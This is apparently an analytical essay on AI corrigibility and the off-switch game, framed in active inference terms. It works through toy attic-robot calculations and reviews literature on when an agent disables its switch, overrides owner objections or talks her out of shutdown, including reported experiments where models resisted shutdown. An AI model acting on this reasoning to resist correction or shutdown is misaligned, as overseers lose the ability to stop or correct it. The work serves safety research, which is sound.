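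An agent can choose the sixth option only if its planner can represent it. An agent that scores one move at a time has no reason to disable its off switch, because that move alone brings neither payoff nor information.

The standard active inference planner compares fixed sequences of actions. It can consider disabling the switch, reading the letter and throwing the box out, but it can't consider reading the letter and then doing what the letter says. At $p = 0.7$ and $r = 0.8$, the sequence that disables the switch scores $0.4\lambda + 0.61$, and waiting scores $0.5\lambda + 0.16$. The robot therefore disables the switch if $\lambda$ is below about 4.5, and it does so only for the information in the letter.

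Sophisticated inference lets later actions depend on earlier observations, so it can represent the whole plan. The sixth option then scores $0.7\lambda + 0.61$ and beats waiting at every λ. When preferences are strong, the standard planner waits for the owner, but the more capable planner does not. This fits Arbital's argument, which concerns sufficiently advanced AI. An agent that looks further ahead can see the benefit of asking people questions, but also of preventing them from stopping it.

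### The dispute between MIRI and the Berkeley group

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (Alexander, 2022) presents the objection as a response from MIRI, the research organisation associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky, to CHAI, the Berkeley centre founded by Stuart Russell. Its example is an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. While the AI is unsure of the colour, it can ask humans and then go ahead with the paperclips, rather than let humans take over because whatever they made would probably be in the right colour.

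Russell replied to Alexander that "keep observing" is an action, so the off-switch argument applies to it too. The AI should announce that it intends to keep observing and let the human stop it. Russell sees no problem if observing is certain to be harmless, and if it is not, the AI has a reason to ask. This works if the human never errs, but it can fail if she does. Suppose the owner of the papers wrongly refuses one time in five. At 90% confidence, asking her permission to read the letter would lower the robot's score by $0.18\lambda$ plus 0.065 nats, so the robot would prefer to read the letter without asking.

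Russell also objected that an AI could become certain of a terrible goal only if its prior gave zero probability to everything better. He added that even a prior that excluded the correct goal might do little harm if it included a close substitute that would give people 99.9% of the utility they could have had. Yudkowsky answered that the AI can act without being certain. It stops investigating once the expected benefit of more evidence is too small to justify gathering it, and then acts on the average of the remaining possibilities. He expects that average to be far from human values under any learning rule that people currently know how to state.

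Russell and Alexander mean different things by a small error. Russell measures it by how well people fare when the AI pursues the substitute. Alexander compares utility functions and says the objection still applies when they differ by 0.1%. Two functions can be similar almost everywhere but have very different best outcomes. Arbital accepts that the conflict may disappear if the best outcomes coincide or are close enough.

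Alexander concludes that the dispute depends on whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of what humans want that can't be corrected. Russell assumes a prior broad enough to include the truth or a good substitute, so that learning leads to a safe outcome. Yudkowsky assumes that nobody yet knows how to write such a prior. Neither argues that an agent has a positive reason to defer once it has finished learning. In Russell's account, an AI that is already certain what the human will decide is indifferent between asking and acting.

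They also disagree about how much a rule for learning human values would achieve. Russell compares writing such a rule to writing a square-root algorithm instead of guessing the root of an enormous number. Yudkowsky agrees that the rule is probably much simpler than a full description of human values, and that a perfect one would produce an AI that nobody needed to correct. But he argues that if the programmers left out a line of code, the AI would not let them add it later.

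### Is uncertainty to blame?

Some researchers think uncertainty is not the cause of the problems this objection raises. Suppose the true utility function is among the AI's candidates and its beliefs are well calibrated. If it resists shutdown because it expects to serve people better by running, it is usually right, and the people trying to shut it down are making a mistake. If it is wrong, its prior or its reasoning is flawed, and such flaws would undermine most other designs too. On this view, an AI that learned well would be aligned without being corrigible, and that would be acceptable.

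This is a good defence of having AI learn values from people, but it gives up the protection against designers' mistakes that made the off-switch game attractive. People who want corrigible AI generally expect such mistakes and want a safeguard that works despite them.

A more modest hope is that AI systems will take a long time to finish learning. If uncertainty kept them deferential for some years, researchers could use that time to improve their models of human preferences. The sixth option undermines this hope in particular, because an agent that foresees the end of its learning may start resisting shutdown long before then.

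### Arguments from 2025 and 2026

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, considers agents that treat their goals as settled and see no corrective value in human intervention. For almost any such goal, people's power to override the agent lowers its expected success. Clark accepts that an agent that is uncertain of its objective prefers to defer if it is well calibrated and the humans are rational. The sixth option concerns agents that are uncertain now but expect to have settled goals later.

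Clark also points out that a correctly specified goal of human welfare would rule out killing people, but it would not rule out making sure they never use their override, since that need not harm anyone. An agent could therefore carry out the sixth option without touching the switch. For example, the attic robot might talk its owner out of pressing it.

Thorstad is more sceptical that AI would be hard to shut down when it matters, and distinguishes what an agent prefers unconditionally from what it prefers after someone makes a request. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something it has found on a walk, but drops it when asked. An uncertain AI might behave similarly, because it learns something about what people want from a request to shut down. A fully updated agent already knows what they want, so it would need some other reason to comply.

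The experiments that Thorstad reviews do not test whether an agent would avoid shutdown because it expects to learn later. In one, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models maths problems and warned them partway through that the next request for a problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, including OpenAI's o3, resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. But they had a task to finish, and they would not have learned anything about anyone's preferences by staying on.

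In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, Gillen (2025) quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's argument that an AI with only a rough knowledge of its overseer's preferences should still help people correct it, because it knows the overseer would want its understanding to improve. Gillen doubts that this cooperation would last. Engineers can fix the faults that appear in tests, but others may appear only after the AI has learned much more and helped to redesign itself.

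One commenter on the post replies that fully updated deference is impossible, because a rational agent whose mind people kept changing would eventually conclude that they were confused or untruthful. A sound learner defers less as it needs less correction, but strong enough evidence can still change its mind. The commenter suggests that about 30 bits of contrary evidence, or odds of a billion to one, should make an AI look for explanations it had not considered.

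A refusal from an owner who is right 90% of the time provides 3.2 bits of evidence, so ten refusals would be enough if her mistakes were independent. But if the robot thinks she is repeating one mistake, the later refusals add almost no evidence. Bayes' rule also only moves probability among hypotheses the agent already has, so a designer would have to provide separately for a search for new explanations.

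The expected change in a Bayesian's belief must be zero, but the commenter is wrong to add that the next change is as likely to be downward as upward. A robot that is 99% confident can expect frequent small rises in confidence and a rare large fall, so it may go a long time without seeing evidence that makes it reconsider.

Gillen answers that this kind of learner is not corrigible, because it accepts correction only until it has made enough updates. Corrigibility is supposed to keep an agent correctable even when its designers have given it the wrong goals. An agent that has good reason, by its own standards, to stop listening does not provide that protection.

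## What if the agent is confident about human preferences and wrong?

An agent with a flawed model of a person can become sure of something false, and it then overrules her when she is right to object. This can happen if its prior is too confident, its hypotheses leave out what she wants, or it misunderstands how her behaviour relates to her wishes. The attic calculations follow from the definitions and are not published findings.

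### A prior that is too confident

Suppose the owner wants to keep the box of papers, but the attic robot starts out 99% confident that she wants it gone. It listens to her objections and then decides for itself. If it takes her to be right 80% of the time, an objection is four times as likely if she wants the box as if she doesn't, so each one divides the robot's odds by four. Its confidence falls below one half after $n$ objections if

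$$\left(\frac{r}{1-r}\right)^n > \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The starting odds are 99 to 1. Three objections divide them by 64 and four divide them by 256, so the robot needs four. If it starts at $p = 1$, no number of objections is enough, because the alternative has probability zero and Bayes' rule only multiplies that zero.

| Starting confidence | Objections needed, $r = 0.6$ | Objections needed, $r = 0.8$ | Objections needed, $r$ also uncertain |
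|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 12 | 4 | 5 |
| 0.9999 | 23 | 7 | 15 |
| 0.999999 | 35 | 10 | 37 |
| 1 | never | never | never |

The last column describes a robot that is also learning how reliable its owner is. It starts as if it had seen her make eight right decisions and two wrong ones, so its initial estimate of her reliability is also 80%. It then treats each objection partly as evidence that she wants the box and partly as evidence that she makes mistakes, so a very confident robot needs far more objections.

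These counts also assume that the owner never approves by mistake. If she is right 80% of the time, she sometimes does, and each mistaken approval cancels one objection. With $r$ fixed at 0.8, it then takes about 7 decisions on average for the robot's confidence to fall from 99% to below one half, and about 12 from 99.99%.

The robot must also hear the objections. In the off-switch game with λ = 1 and a hidden result, it stops waiting for this owner once its confidence passes about 88%, so at 99% it throws out the box before she can object. If her objections reach it some other way, two of them lower its confidence to 86%, so it starts waiting again.

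The owner may not know how many objections it takes to change the robot's mind. Benavoli and colleagues assume in their example that both players know the robot's prior, but they concede that this is unlikely in practice. If the owner doesn't know the prior, then after three failed objections she cannot tell whether a fourth would work or whether none will.

### Overconfidence from approximate updating

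An agent can also become overconfident by taking shortcuts when it updates its beliefs. Many active inference models use a mean-field approximation, which treats the hidden states at different times as independent. *Neuronal message passing using Mean-field, Bethe, and Marginal approximations* (Parr, Markovic and colleagues, 2019) compared this shortcut with exact updating in a simulation. Two hidden shapes changed at random over 15 time steps, and the observations gave information about only one of them.

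After a single observation, the mean-field agent was nearly certain about almost every present and future state. It was confident even about the shape it had no information on, although its uncertainty about that shape should have grown with time. It made the same four errors as the exact method, plus four more because it trusted its expectations over contradictory observations. Its beliefs diverged from the exact ones by a total of 86.06 nats. A corrected scheme, marginal message passing, diverged by only 3.79 nats and tended to be underconfident.

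This was one simulation of one small model, but the same formulas show how the problem could affect deference. Suppose the attic robot knows that its owner wants old papers gone, and that each month there is a 10% chance that she changes her mind. If it hears nothing for six months, it should be 63% confident that she still wants them gone, and should ask her. With the mean-field formula and a model that extends several months ahead, it would be about 98.6% confident and would go ahead without asking. With marginal message passing, it would be about 51% confident.

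Parr and colleagues note that the difference would largely disappear if the hidden states changed predictably. A fixed preference is the simplest case, so the danger is greatest when people's preferences drift.

### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

A designer is unlikely to set a robot's confidence to exactly one on purpose, but can do so by accident by leaving out a hypothesis. Suppose the attic robot considers only whether the owner wants her papers recycled or shredded. She wants to keep them, so she objects to both. Under either hypothesis, objecting to both must be a mistake, so the robot can only conclude that she is less reliable than it thought.

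If the robot again starts with a tally of eight right decisions and two wrong ones, six objections lower its estimate of her reliability to 50%, and it stops giving her decisions any weight. After ten objections the estimate is 40%. If the robot applies this estimate to other boxes, where it does have the right hypotheses, it will treat her objection as evidence that a box should go, so protesting about the papers also makes her less able to correct the robot about other things.

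Milli and colleagues tested such omissions in their game of repeated orders, in which an action's reward is a weighted sum of its features. When the robot's model lacked some of the features the human cared about, the robot was less obedient than it should have been and could do worse than one that always obeyed. When the model contained extra, irrelevant features, the robot was more obedient than with the true model and still eventually earned as much as possible. Extra features give the robot more ways to make sense of an order, so it is less likely to treat the order as a mistake.

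They also give a case in which a robot never follows a particular order. Three actions have the features (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). No weights on these features make the middle action better than both of the others, so a robot that trusts this model will always override an order to take it. If the middle action is to do nothing, the robot's model allows no reason for anyone to want it to stop.

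Milli and colleagues recommend erring on the side of a more complex model. For an active inference agent, this means including more hidden factors in its model of what people want. But larger models are harder to update exactly, and Parr and colleagues expect mean-field errors to grow with the number of possible states. A designer who adds factors to keep an agent uncertain may therefore have to use an approximation that makes it overconfident.

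A robot can sometimes detect that its model lacks features. Milli and colleagues have the robot obey the first ten orders even if it disagrees. For each order, it calculates which feature weights would make that order most probable, then checks whether it would have chosen the same action using those weights. With a complete model, the actions should nearly always match. If they differ too often, the robot concludes that its model is missing features and obeys from then on. In simulations, this check improved results when features were missing and did no lasting harm when none were.

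### A sign error in the reward function

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines an AI that has the right beliefs about the human but calculates her reward with the wrong formula. The human has a parameter θ, equally likely to be 0 or 1, which only she knows. The AI chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth $2 - 52\theta$. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, which makes the AI calculate the risky action's value as $2 + 52\theta$. The AI does not consider that its formula may be wrong.

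| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 1 | 1 |
| Risky action, true value | 2 | −50 |
| Risky action, as the faulty AI calculates it | 2 | 54 |

The faulty AI always takes the risky action, because both 2 and 54 are more than 1. The human's orders can reveal θ to it, but neither value changes its choice. There is a 5% chance that the AI is faulty and θ is 1, which results in −50 and so contributes −2.5 to the expected value of the game. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the other 95% of cases contribute at most 1.9. The human therefore loses on average whatever orders she gives.

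Carey then adds a shutdown command, which the human can give after the AI has started the risky action but before the harm occurs. Shutdown is worth 0. An AI that decides for itself whether to comply compares 0 with 54 and continues, so the −2.5 remains.

Programming the AI to shut down whenever it receives the command solves this problem. The human orders the safe action first and then orders a shutdown if the AI does something else. A working AI takes the safe action, which is worth 1, and a faulty one shuts down, which is worth 0. The expected value is $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.9$.

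This solution works only while the AI cannot avoid the point where the human can give the command. If another route leads to the same outcome, the faulty AI takes it, and the result is −2.5 again. Carey also tries rewarding the AI for shutting down, but a large enough reward makes a working AI switch itself off too.

In active inference terms, the agent has a correct belief about the hidden state θ but the wrong preference distribution. For a faulty agent at even odds about θ, continuing has an average pragmatic value of $28\lambda$. A shutdown command from a reliable human shows that θ is 1, which raises the value to $54\lambda$. The agent therefore interprets the command correctly but favors continuing more strongly than before.

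Curiosity does not help either, because none of the agent's hidden states represents the possibility that its preferences are wrong. A designer could add such a state. If the agent gave a 10% probability to a sign error, it would value continuing at $0.9 \times (-50) + 0.1 \times 54 = -39.6$ when θ is 1, so it would shut down. But the designer must anticipate the error to include it. Carey points out that a complete safeguard of this kind would have to make the AI uncertain about everything that could matter, which is computationally intractable.

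The example's numbers are illustrative and do not estimate how often such errors occur. The example matters because the results in favour of value learning assume the AI correctly infers the human's reward, and an off switch is meant for cases where that assumption has failed.

Carey also shows how an error could get past the trial period that Milli and colleagues propose. Suppose the human always orders the better of two actions, but the AI's model represents both as the same action. The AI predicts her orders perfectly and passes the trial. When it later carries out that action, it always performs the worse of the two. If the better action was to shut down, the AI will permanently ignore shutdown commands while believing that it agrees with her.

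### A wrong model of how people behave

*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) describes the off-switch game with two probabilities, one for the agent's belief about what the human prefers and one for whether the human acts rationally. These correspond to $p$ and $r$, and the agent can be wrong about either.

If the agent underestimates how reliable its owner is, it ignores good advice. Suppose it is 70% confident, with good reason, and she is right 90% of the time, but it thinks she is right only 60% of the time. If we set aside any epistemic value, the agent acts, which is worth 0.4, although waiting would have been worth 0.6. If it overestimates her reliability, it learns too much from what she says. Suppose she is busy and approves whatever it proposes, so her approvals carry no information. If the agent starts at even odds and believes that each approval is independent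 and 90% reliable, two approvals will make it 98.8% confident.

The effect of such errors depends on how the robot learns. Milli and colleagues compare a robot that uses only the weights that best explain the human's orders with the optimal robot, which combines the orders with a prior. If the first robot is wrong about how erratic the human is, all its estimated weights change by the same factor, so it still chooses the same action. The optimal robot may choose differently, because its estimate of her reliability affects how much it relies on her orders rather than its prior.

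An active inference agent also has a prior, so it shares the optimal robot's weakness. A designer could avoid the problem in the game of repeated orders by having the agent use a single best estimate, but in the off-switch game that would remove the agent's reason to wait, as Benavoli and colleagues found.

Inverse reinforcement learning, the standard method of inferring a person's reward function from her behaviour, usually assumes that she chooses rationally, apart from some random noise. Real people are more complicated. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors in the usual assumptions a learner can tolerate. A learner that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour can tolerate none. One that assumes the noisy error curve used in the off-switch game can be wrong about the amount of noise and still rank all courses of action correctly.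 If it only has to identify the best one, it is enough that the person chooses the best actions most often. But it may fail to identify even the best one if it is wrong about how much she discounts the future or what she thinks her actions lead to.

That analysis required the learned reward to give exactly the right answer. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) found that a small mistake about the person can lead to a large mistake about her reward. On their scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that two rewards rank all courses of action identically, an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor can produce an error of 0.5, which means the two rewards are nearly unrelated.

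The discount factor shows how this can happen. Let $R$ be a reward function and $\Phi$ any function of the state. If a person discounts the future by $\delta$ per step, her behaviour is the same under $R$ as under

$$R + \delta\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where the agent moves from state $s$ to $s'$. What she gains from the added terms at one step she gives back at the next. A learner that assumes a discount factor of $\delta$ therefore cannot tell these rewards apart. But if her real discount factor is $\delta'$, the terms no longer cancel, and the two rewards differ in effect by $(\delta - \delta')\,\Phi(s')$ at each step. Since $\Phi$ can be as large as one likes, this can outweigh $R$ however close the two discount factors are.

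These worst cases show that a learner with a slightly wrong model has no guarantee of accuracy, but they don't show that it will usually be far off. A learner whose prior favours simple rewards with moderate values would give little weight to an enormous $\Phi$. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of the negative results, but the restricted set must still contain the true reward, and the designer again risks leaving it out. In a longer treatment, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), they cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of behaviour caused large errors in practice, though better models reduced them.

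### How gracefully does deference fail?

Freedman and Gleave, in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, change the assumptions of the off-switch game one at a time. They first let the game run for 100 rounds. If the human tells the AI to shut down because its first proposal is bad, the AI does better to learn from her decision but ignore the command, doing nothing that round and proposing something else in the next. They can restore obedience by letting her answer "wait" as well as "go ahead" or "shut down". The AI can then infer from a shutdown command that she has no better proposal to wait for.

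This repair depends on her answering correctly, which becomes harder as plans become longer and more complicated. A designer could keep the AI deferential by making it believe that she never errs, but if she then approves a plan with a subtle harm in it, the AI will conclude that she wants that harm.

Freedman and Gleave find it somewhat reassuring that their agents, when they disobey, typically pause or wait for more information and are unlikely to carry out the plan the human rejected. They suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree and studying which approximate forms are safe enough. However, their agents have a correct model of how the human's answers relate to what she wants. Carey's faulty AI does not pause, because it calculates that it has no reason for caution.

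A commenter on their post similarly argues that human irrationality does little damage if the AI knows exactly how people are irrational and its prior covers what they might want. If an agent causes trouble after it has finished learning, the reason is that its model of human irrationality is wrong or its prior leaves out what people want. One of the post's authors agrees that this is a severe problem. He or she thinks nobody can eliminate errors in models of people, and prefers systems that tolerate them, for instance by remaining uncertain about which model of human behaviour is right.

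### Can the agent add the missing hypothesis?

Active inference researchers respond to the problem of omitted hypotheses by arguing that an agent can also learn and revise its model's structure, meaning which hidden variables exist and how they affect one another. Da Costa and colleagues base their alignment proposal on this. The agent compares structures by their model evidence, which is higher for models that predict accurately and lower for models that are more complex.

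The attic robot shows why this could work. Its original model treats every objection as a mistake and predicts one only 20% of the time. A model in which the owner wants to keep her papers predicts an objection 80% of the time. Ten objections are therefore $4^{10}$, or about a million, times more probable under the second model. The robot should adopt that model even if it initially seemed almost a million times less plausible. Structure learning can add a hypothesis that the original model omitted, and evidence can then overcome its low initial probability.

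But the robot could instead add the hypothesis that the owner wants the papers gone and, out of sentiment, gives the wrong answer about old papers four times in five. This also predicts an objection 80% of the time, so no number of objections can distinguish it from the hypothesis that she wants to keep them. Skalse and Abate discuss impossibility results by Armstrong and Mindermann for this kind of problem. If a learner infers both a person's reward and her way of choosing from the same data, and prefers the simplest combination, some of the solutions it could reach will be badly wrong. An active inference agent that compares structures by their evidence has a similar preference for simplicity.

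A designer can help by building in the assumption that people are usually right about their own belongings. That is much easier to state than a full list of what they want, and it would settle the attic case. But it is still a prior about human behaviour, and it will be wrong about some people and some decisions.

Finding the right structure is also hard in practice. Da Costa and colleagues note that the number of possible structures grows faster than exponentially with the number of hidden variables, and that several may fit the data equally well even with unlimited data. They advise considering more than one, because an agent that commits to a single structure is likely to overfit. They also expect agents to revise structure more slowly than other beliefs, because doing so takes more data. An agent may therefore act on the wrong structure for some time, and the papers may be gone before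 it has reason to reconsider.

Structure learning works in some settings. Da Costa and colleagues cite AXIOM, an active inference system that learned to play arcade games within 10,000 steps by building a model of the objects on the screen. Inferring the structure of another mind is harder, and no agent yet has the ability their proposal requires.

Even an agent with that ability might not correct an error in its aims. If Carey's sign error were in the observation model, so that the agent mistook dissatisfaction for satisfaction, a better model of people could reveal the mistake. But if a programmer reversed the built-in preference for low harm in Da Costa and colleagues' design, a better understanding of people would make the agent more effective at harming them.

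## Do precision settings change the answer?

A designer who can't be sure that they have modelled a person correctly might still try to keep an active inference agent deferential by tuning its precision parameters. Preference precision λ sets how strongly the agent prefers some outcomes to others, and policy precision γ sets how consistently it picks its best-scoring plan. Another precision sets how much weight it gives to human signals, such as objections. Each can change when or how often the attic robot defers, but none gives it a reason to defer once it is certain what the person wants. The attic figures follow from the definitions and are not published findings.

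### Preference precision

λ multiplies a plan's pragmatic value and leaves its epistemic value alone. *Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration* names two factors that set the balance between pursuing goals and exploring: the precision of the preferences and the agent's uncertainty about the world. Both appear in the robot's threshold for deferring. Suppose the robot won't see the result of its action and is more confident than its owner is reliable. Waiting then lowers her expected payoff by $p-r$ and yields $I$ nats of information, so the robot defers only if

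$$\lambda < \frac{I}{p-r}.$$

The table shows this threshold for an owner who is right 80% of the time.

| Confidence $p$ | Information $I$ (nats) | Payoff lost by waiting, $p-r$ | Robot defers if λ is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.102 | 0.05 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.073 | 0.10 | 0.73 |
| 0.99 | 0.0082 | 0.19 | 0.043 |
| 0.999 | 0.0008 | 0.199 | 0.004 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | no value |

Near certainty, the information shrinks in proportion to the robot's remaining doubt, while the payoff lost by waiting levels off at $1-r$. The threshold is then approximately

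$$(1-p)\,\frac{(2r-1)\ln\frac{r}{1-r}}{1-r},$$

or about $4.2(1-p)$ for this owner. Any fixed λ above zero therefore becomes too large at some confidence short of one. With λ = 1 the robot stops deferring at about 88%, with λ = 0.1 at 97.8%, and with λ = 0.01 at 99.76%.

It takes little evidence to make up these differences. If the robot starts at even odds and asks relatives who are each right nine times in ten, it stops deferring after one agrees at λ = 1, after two at λ = 0.1 and after three at λ = 0.01. Each tenfold cut in the weight the robot gives the owner's satisfaction keeps it deferring for one more conversation.

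A designer could instead let λ fall as the robot learns. If λ is always four times the remaining doubt, it stays under the threshold, and the robot defers at every level of confidence short of certainty. But the robot then cares less about satisfying the owner as it learns what would satisfy her, and not at all once it is certain.

### What a low λ costs

If the designer sets λ at 0.02 and the robot is 99% confident, the robot waits. Waiting is worth 0.79 to the owner on average, while acting would be worth 0.98, so the owner loses an average of 0.19 on every box of this kind.

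A low λ also makes the robot a poor worker in other ways, because it raises the relative value of all information, including information that has nothing to do with the owner's approval. At λ = 0.02, learning the answer to a yes-or-no question at even odds is worth as much to the robot as correctly throwing out 35 boxes. If its model contains open questions about the owner's old letters, the robot will read the letters instead of clearing the attic.

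If its owner shuts it down, the robot loses what it would have learned from later jobs, and a low λ doesn't reduce that loss either. At 90% confidence, a refusal has a probability of 26%, so a single later question at even odds subtracts 0.18 nats from the score of waiting. The robot would gain only 0.07 nats from the owner's decision, and the payoff already favours acting, so it won't wait at any λ. At this confidence, lowering λ prolongs deference only if the robot has almost nothing else left to learn.

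At λ = 0, the robot has no preferences left. If it can't see results, it waits whenever it could learn anything from her decision, because acting and shutting down both score zero. But it no longer chooses its proposals for her benefit. It would sooner propose throwing out a box that it thinks she is as likely to want kept as gone, where it expects to learn 0.19 nats from her decision, than one that it is 99% sure she wants gone. Once it is certain what she wants, all its options score zero and it has no reason to pick one over another.

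Sajid, Ball and colleagues ran an agent of this kind in FrozenLake, the grid with a goal and a hole. In one version they swapped the goal and the hole five times over 500 episodes. The agent with preferences recovered within an episode of each swap and averaged 98.9 out of 100. The agent without preferences averaged 50.2, about the same as when the layout never changed. They add that an agent without preferences no longer behaves purposefully once it has learned a stable layout.

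A high λ instead returns the robot to the ordinary off-switch results, as in the limit that *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* analyses. At λ = 10, the robot stops deferring at about 81% confidence, already close to the 80% of a plain utility maximiser.

### A low λ when the robot sees results

All this assumes that the robot never finds out whether it did the right thing. If it can see the owner's reaction, acting is the more informative choice, so lowering λ pushes the robot towards acting, even if the designer meant to make it more deferential. With an owner who is right 80% of the time, a robot that is 50% confident waits only if λ is above 0.83, and one that is 70% confident waits only if λ is above 2.5. Above 80% confidence, payoff and information both favour acting, so no λ makes the robot wait.

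Heins's *Tutorial 2*, a guide to the active inference software pymdp, gives a small example of asking before acting when results are visible. An agent can play one of two slot-machine arms or ask for a hint about which arm is better. Its model gives the better arm an 80% chance of paying out and the other a 20% chance, and assumes hints are right 70% of the time. Heins set the log preference at +2 for a win, −4 for a loss and 0 for neither. In a run of ten rounds, the agent asked for a hint in the first two and played the better arm in the other eight. Heins then raised the log preference for a loss to 0. In the next run, the agent played immediately and lost, then switched arms and won the other nine rounds.

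The scores explain both runs. With the original preferences, playing at even odds has a pragmatic value of −1, compared with 0 for taking a hint. One hint raises the value of playing to −0.28, still too low, and a second raises it to +0.24. With no aversion to losing, playing is worth +1 before any hints.

Heins changed one preference, whereas lowering λ scales them all down. Lowering λ far enough would have the same result, though. At even odds, playing yields 0.19 nats of information and a hint yields 0.08. If the designer reduced both original preferences to less than about a ninth of their size, this difference would outweigh the expected loss, and the agent would play without asking for a hint.

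### Experiments on preference strength

Marković, Stojić and colleagues (2021), in *An empirical evaluation of active inference in multi-armed bandits*, measured how λ affects the reward an agent earns. Their agents repeatedly chose among 10 to 80 slot-machine arms. One arm paid with a probability between 0.55 and 0.70, depending on the difficulty, and the rest paid half the time. The log preferences were +λ for a payout and −λ for none, the same scale as the attic robot's. An approximate version of the agent picks the arm with the highest value of

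$$2\lambda\mu + \frac{1}{2\nu},$$

where $\mu$ is the arm's estimated payout rate and $\nu$ is the number of times the agent has tried it, plus two for its prior. The second term is a bonus for information. At λ = 0.1, it is worth 21 percentage points of payout rate for an arm tried ten times, but only 2.5 points for one tried a hundred times.

Across 1,000 runs per setting, agents with a low λ explored longer and gave up reward, while agents with a high λ committed early, often missing the best arm. The best λ was about 0.1 when the arms stayed the same. When the best arm changed occasionally, the researchers chose 0.5, and the agent then earned more reward than two standard algorithms did in every condition where the difficulty was fixed.

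In the stable task, the agent did well at first but fell behind the standard algorithms after about 10,000 trials with ten arms. Some agents had become overconfident about an inferior arm and stayed with it. So even a λ chosen to suit the task did not keep every agent open to evidence that it was wrong.

The best λ was also smaller in longer runs, which suggested lowering it over time. Marković and colleagues tried a simple schedule for doing so, and also tried having the agent learn λ, but neither gave the long-run performance they wanted. They were aiming for reward, so these results don't rule out a schedule that preserves deference. But the results do suggest that a designer can't assume an agent will find a suitable λ by itself.

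Torresan and colleagues varied the shape of the preferences instead. Agents with hard goals put nearly all their preference on one square of a 3 × 3 grid, while agents with soft goals spread it over the squares according to distance from the goal. The agents had to learn what their moves did while travelling from one corner to the opposite one. Ten agents of each type ran 200 episodes each, with five steps per episode. Six of the 256 possible four-move plans reached the goal.

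Sharper preferences helped only when the designers also supplied an intermediate goal for each step. With intermediate goals, all the hard-goal agents succeeded in every episode from the eighth onwards, while the soft-goal agents took longer and still failed occasionally. Without them, the soft-goal agents spent 15% of their time on the goal square and the hard-goal agents 14.2%. The maximum was 20%, because reaching the goal took four moves and left only the last of the five steps there.

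Without intermediate goals, the agents sometimes rated failing plans better than successful ones because they did not know where the failing plans led. Suppose a hard goal puts 99% of the preference on one of nine squares. A step that certainly ends on another square adds 6.7 nats to the plan's score, where lower is better, while a step that could equally end on any of the nine adds only 3.7. Waiting for an owner has a known result that is not yet the preferred one, so an agent with a hard goal might rate an unfamiliar way around her better than waiting. Softer goals reduce this effect.

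The bandit and grid-world studies show only how preference strength affects exploration and success. They did not test deference, because their agents had no human to consult and no off switch.

### Policy precision

Policy precision γ multiplies a plan's whole score, including both pragmatic and epistemic value, so it can't change which plan ranks first. *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues, 2022) compares γ to an inverse temperature, with lower values making the agent's choice more random.

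The table shows what the attic robot chooses when λ = 1, the owner is right 80% of the time and the result is hidden. In the remaining cases, the robot shuts itself down.

| γ | At 50% confidence: waits | At 50%: acts | At 99% confidence: waits | At 99%: acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 27% | 38% | 45% |
| 5 | 85% | 7% | 29% | 71% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | 3% | 97% |

At precision γ = 1, the confident robot still waits 38% of the time, but only because its choices are partly random. The same randomness makes the uncertain robot bypass its owner 27% of the time, when her judgment is most useful. Random deference is also unlikely to last if the owner is slow to respond. A confident robot with γ = 5 chooses to wait three times in a row only about 2% of the time.

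Low γ can also cancel the effect of low λ, because reducing λ brings the scores closer together. At λ = 0.02 and 99% confidence, waiting scores highest, but only by 0.004 nats. With γ = 1, the robot waits, acts or shuts itself down with a probability of about one third each. γ would have to be about 500 for the robot to wait 90% of the time.

γ can change which plan is most probable if the agent uses other information besides expected free energy. Smith, Friston and Whyte, in *Active Inference Tutorial Scripts*, calculate the probability of a plan as

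$$P(\pi) \propto \exp\big(\ln E(\pi) - \gamma\,G(\pi) - F(\pi)\big),$$

where $E$ is a habit, or built-in tendency to follow the plan, and $F$ measures how badly the plan fits what the agent has already observed. γ multiplies only $G$. If the designer gives waiting ten times the habit weight of acting, the robot at 99% confidence will wait more often than it acts until γ passes about 13. It then waits out of habit, even though acting has the better expected free energy.

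### When the agent infers γ

In many active inference models, the designer sets only a starting value for γ, and the agent then adjusts it. *Evidence for surprise minimization over value maximization in choice behavior* treats γ as a person's confidence in their choices and estimates each person's starting value from choices among snacks.

In the script by Smith and colleagues, the agent adjusts γ by comparing the probabilities of its plans before and after taking $F$ into account. If the new evidence favours plans that already had good scores, γ rises, and if it favours plans with poor scores, γ falls. In their example, one of five plans has an expected free energy of 9.5 and the others about 12.5. An observation then fits the best plan and one other but counts heavily against the remaining three, so γ rises from 1 to about 1.24. If the observation had ruled out only the best plan, γ would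 have fallen to about 0.42.

When an agent's preferred plans keep fitting the evidence, γ rises and the agent follows those plans more consistently. Once acting scores better than waiting, the robot therefore bypasses its owner more reliably, and the deference that a low γ produces by chance disappears as the robot gains confidence in its plans. Evidence against its plan would lower γ, but that makes its choice more random and does not specifically favour waiting. In the one-round off-switch game, γ stays where the designer set it because all the plans fit the past equally well.

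### How much an objection counts

The agent's observation model includes the precision of human signals. For a yes-or-no decision, this precision is $\ln\frac{r}{1-r}$, where $r$ is how often the robot thinks its owner is right. Each objection she makes lowers the robot's log odds that the box should go by this amount, which is 1.4 nats when $r$ is 80%, 0.4 at 60%, and zero at 50%.

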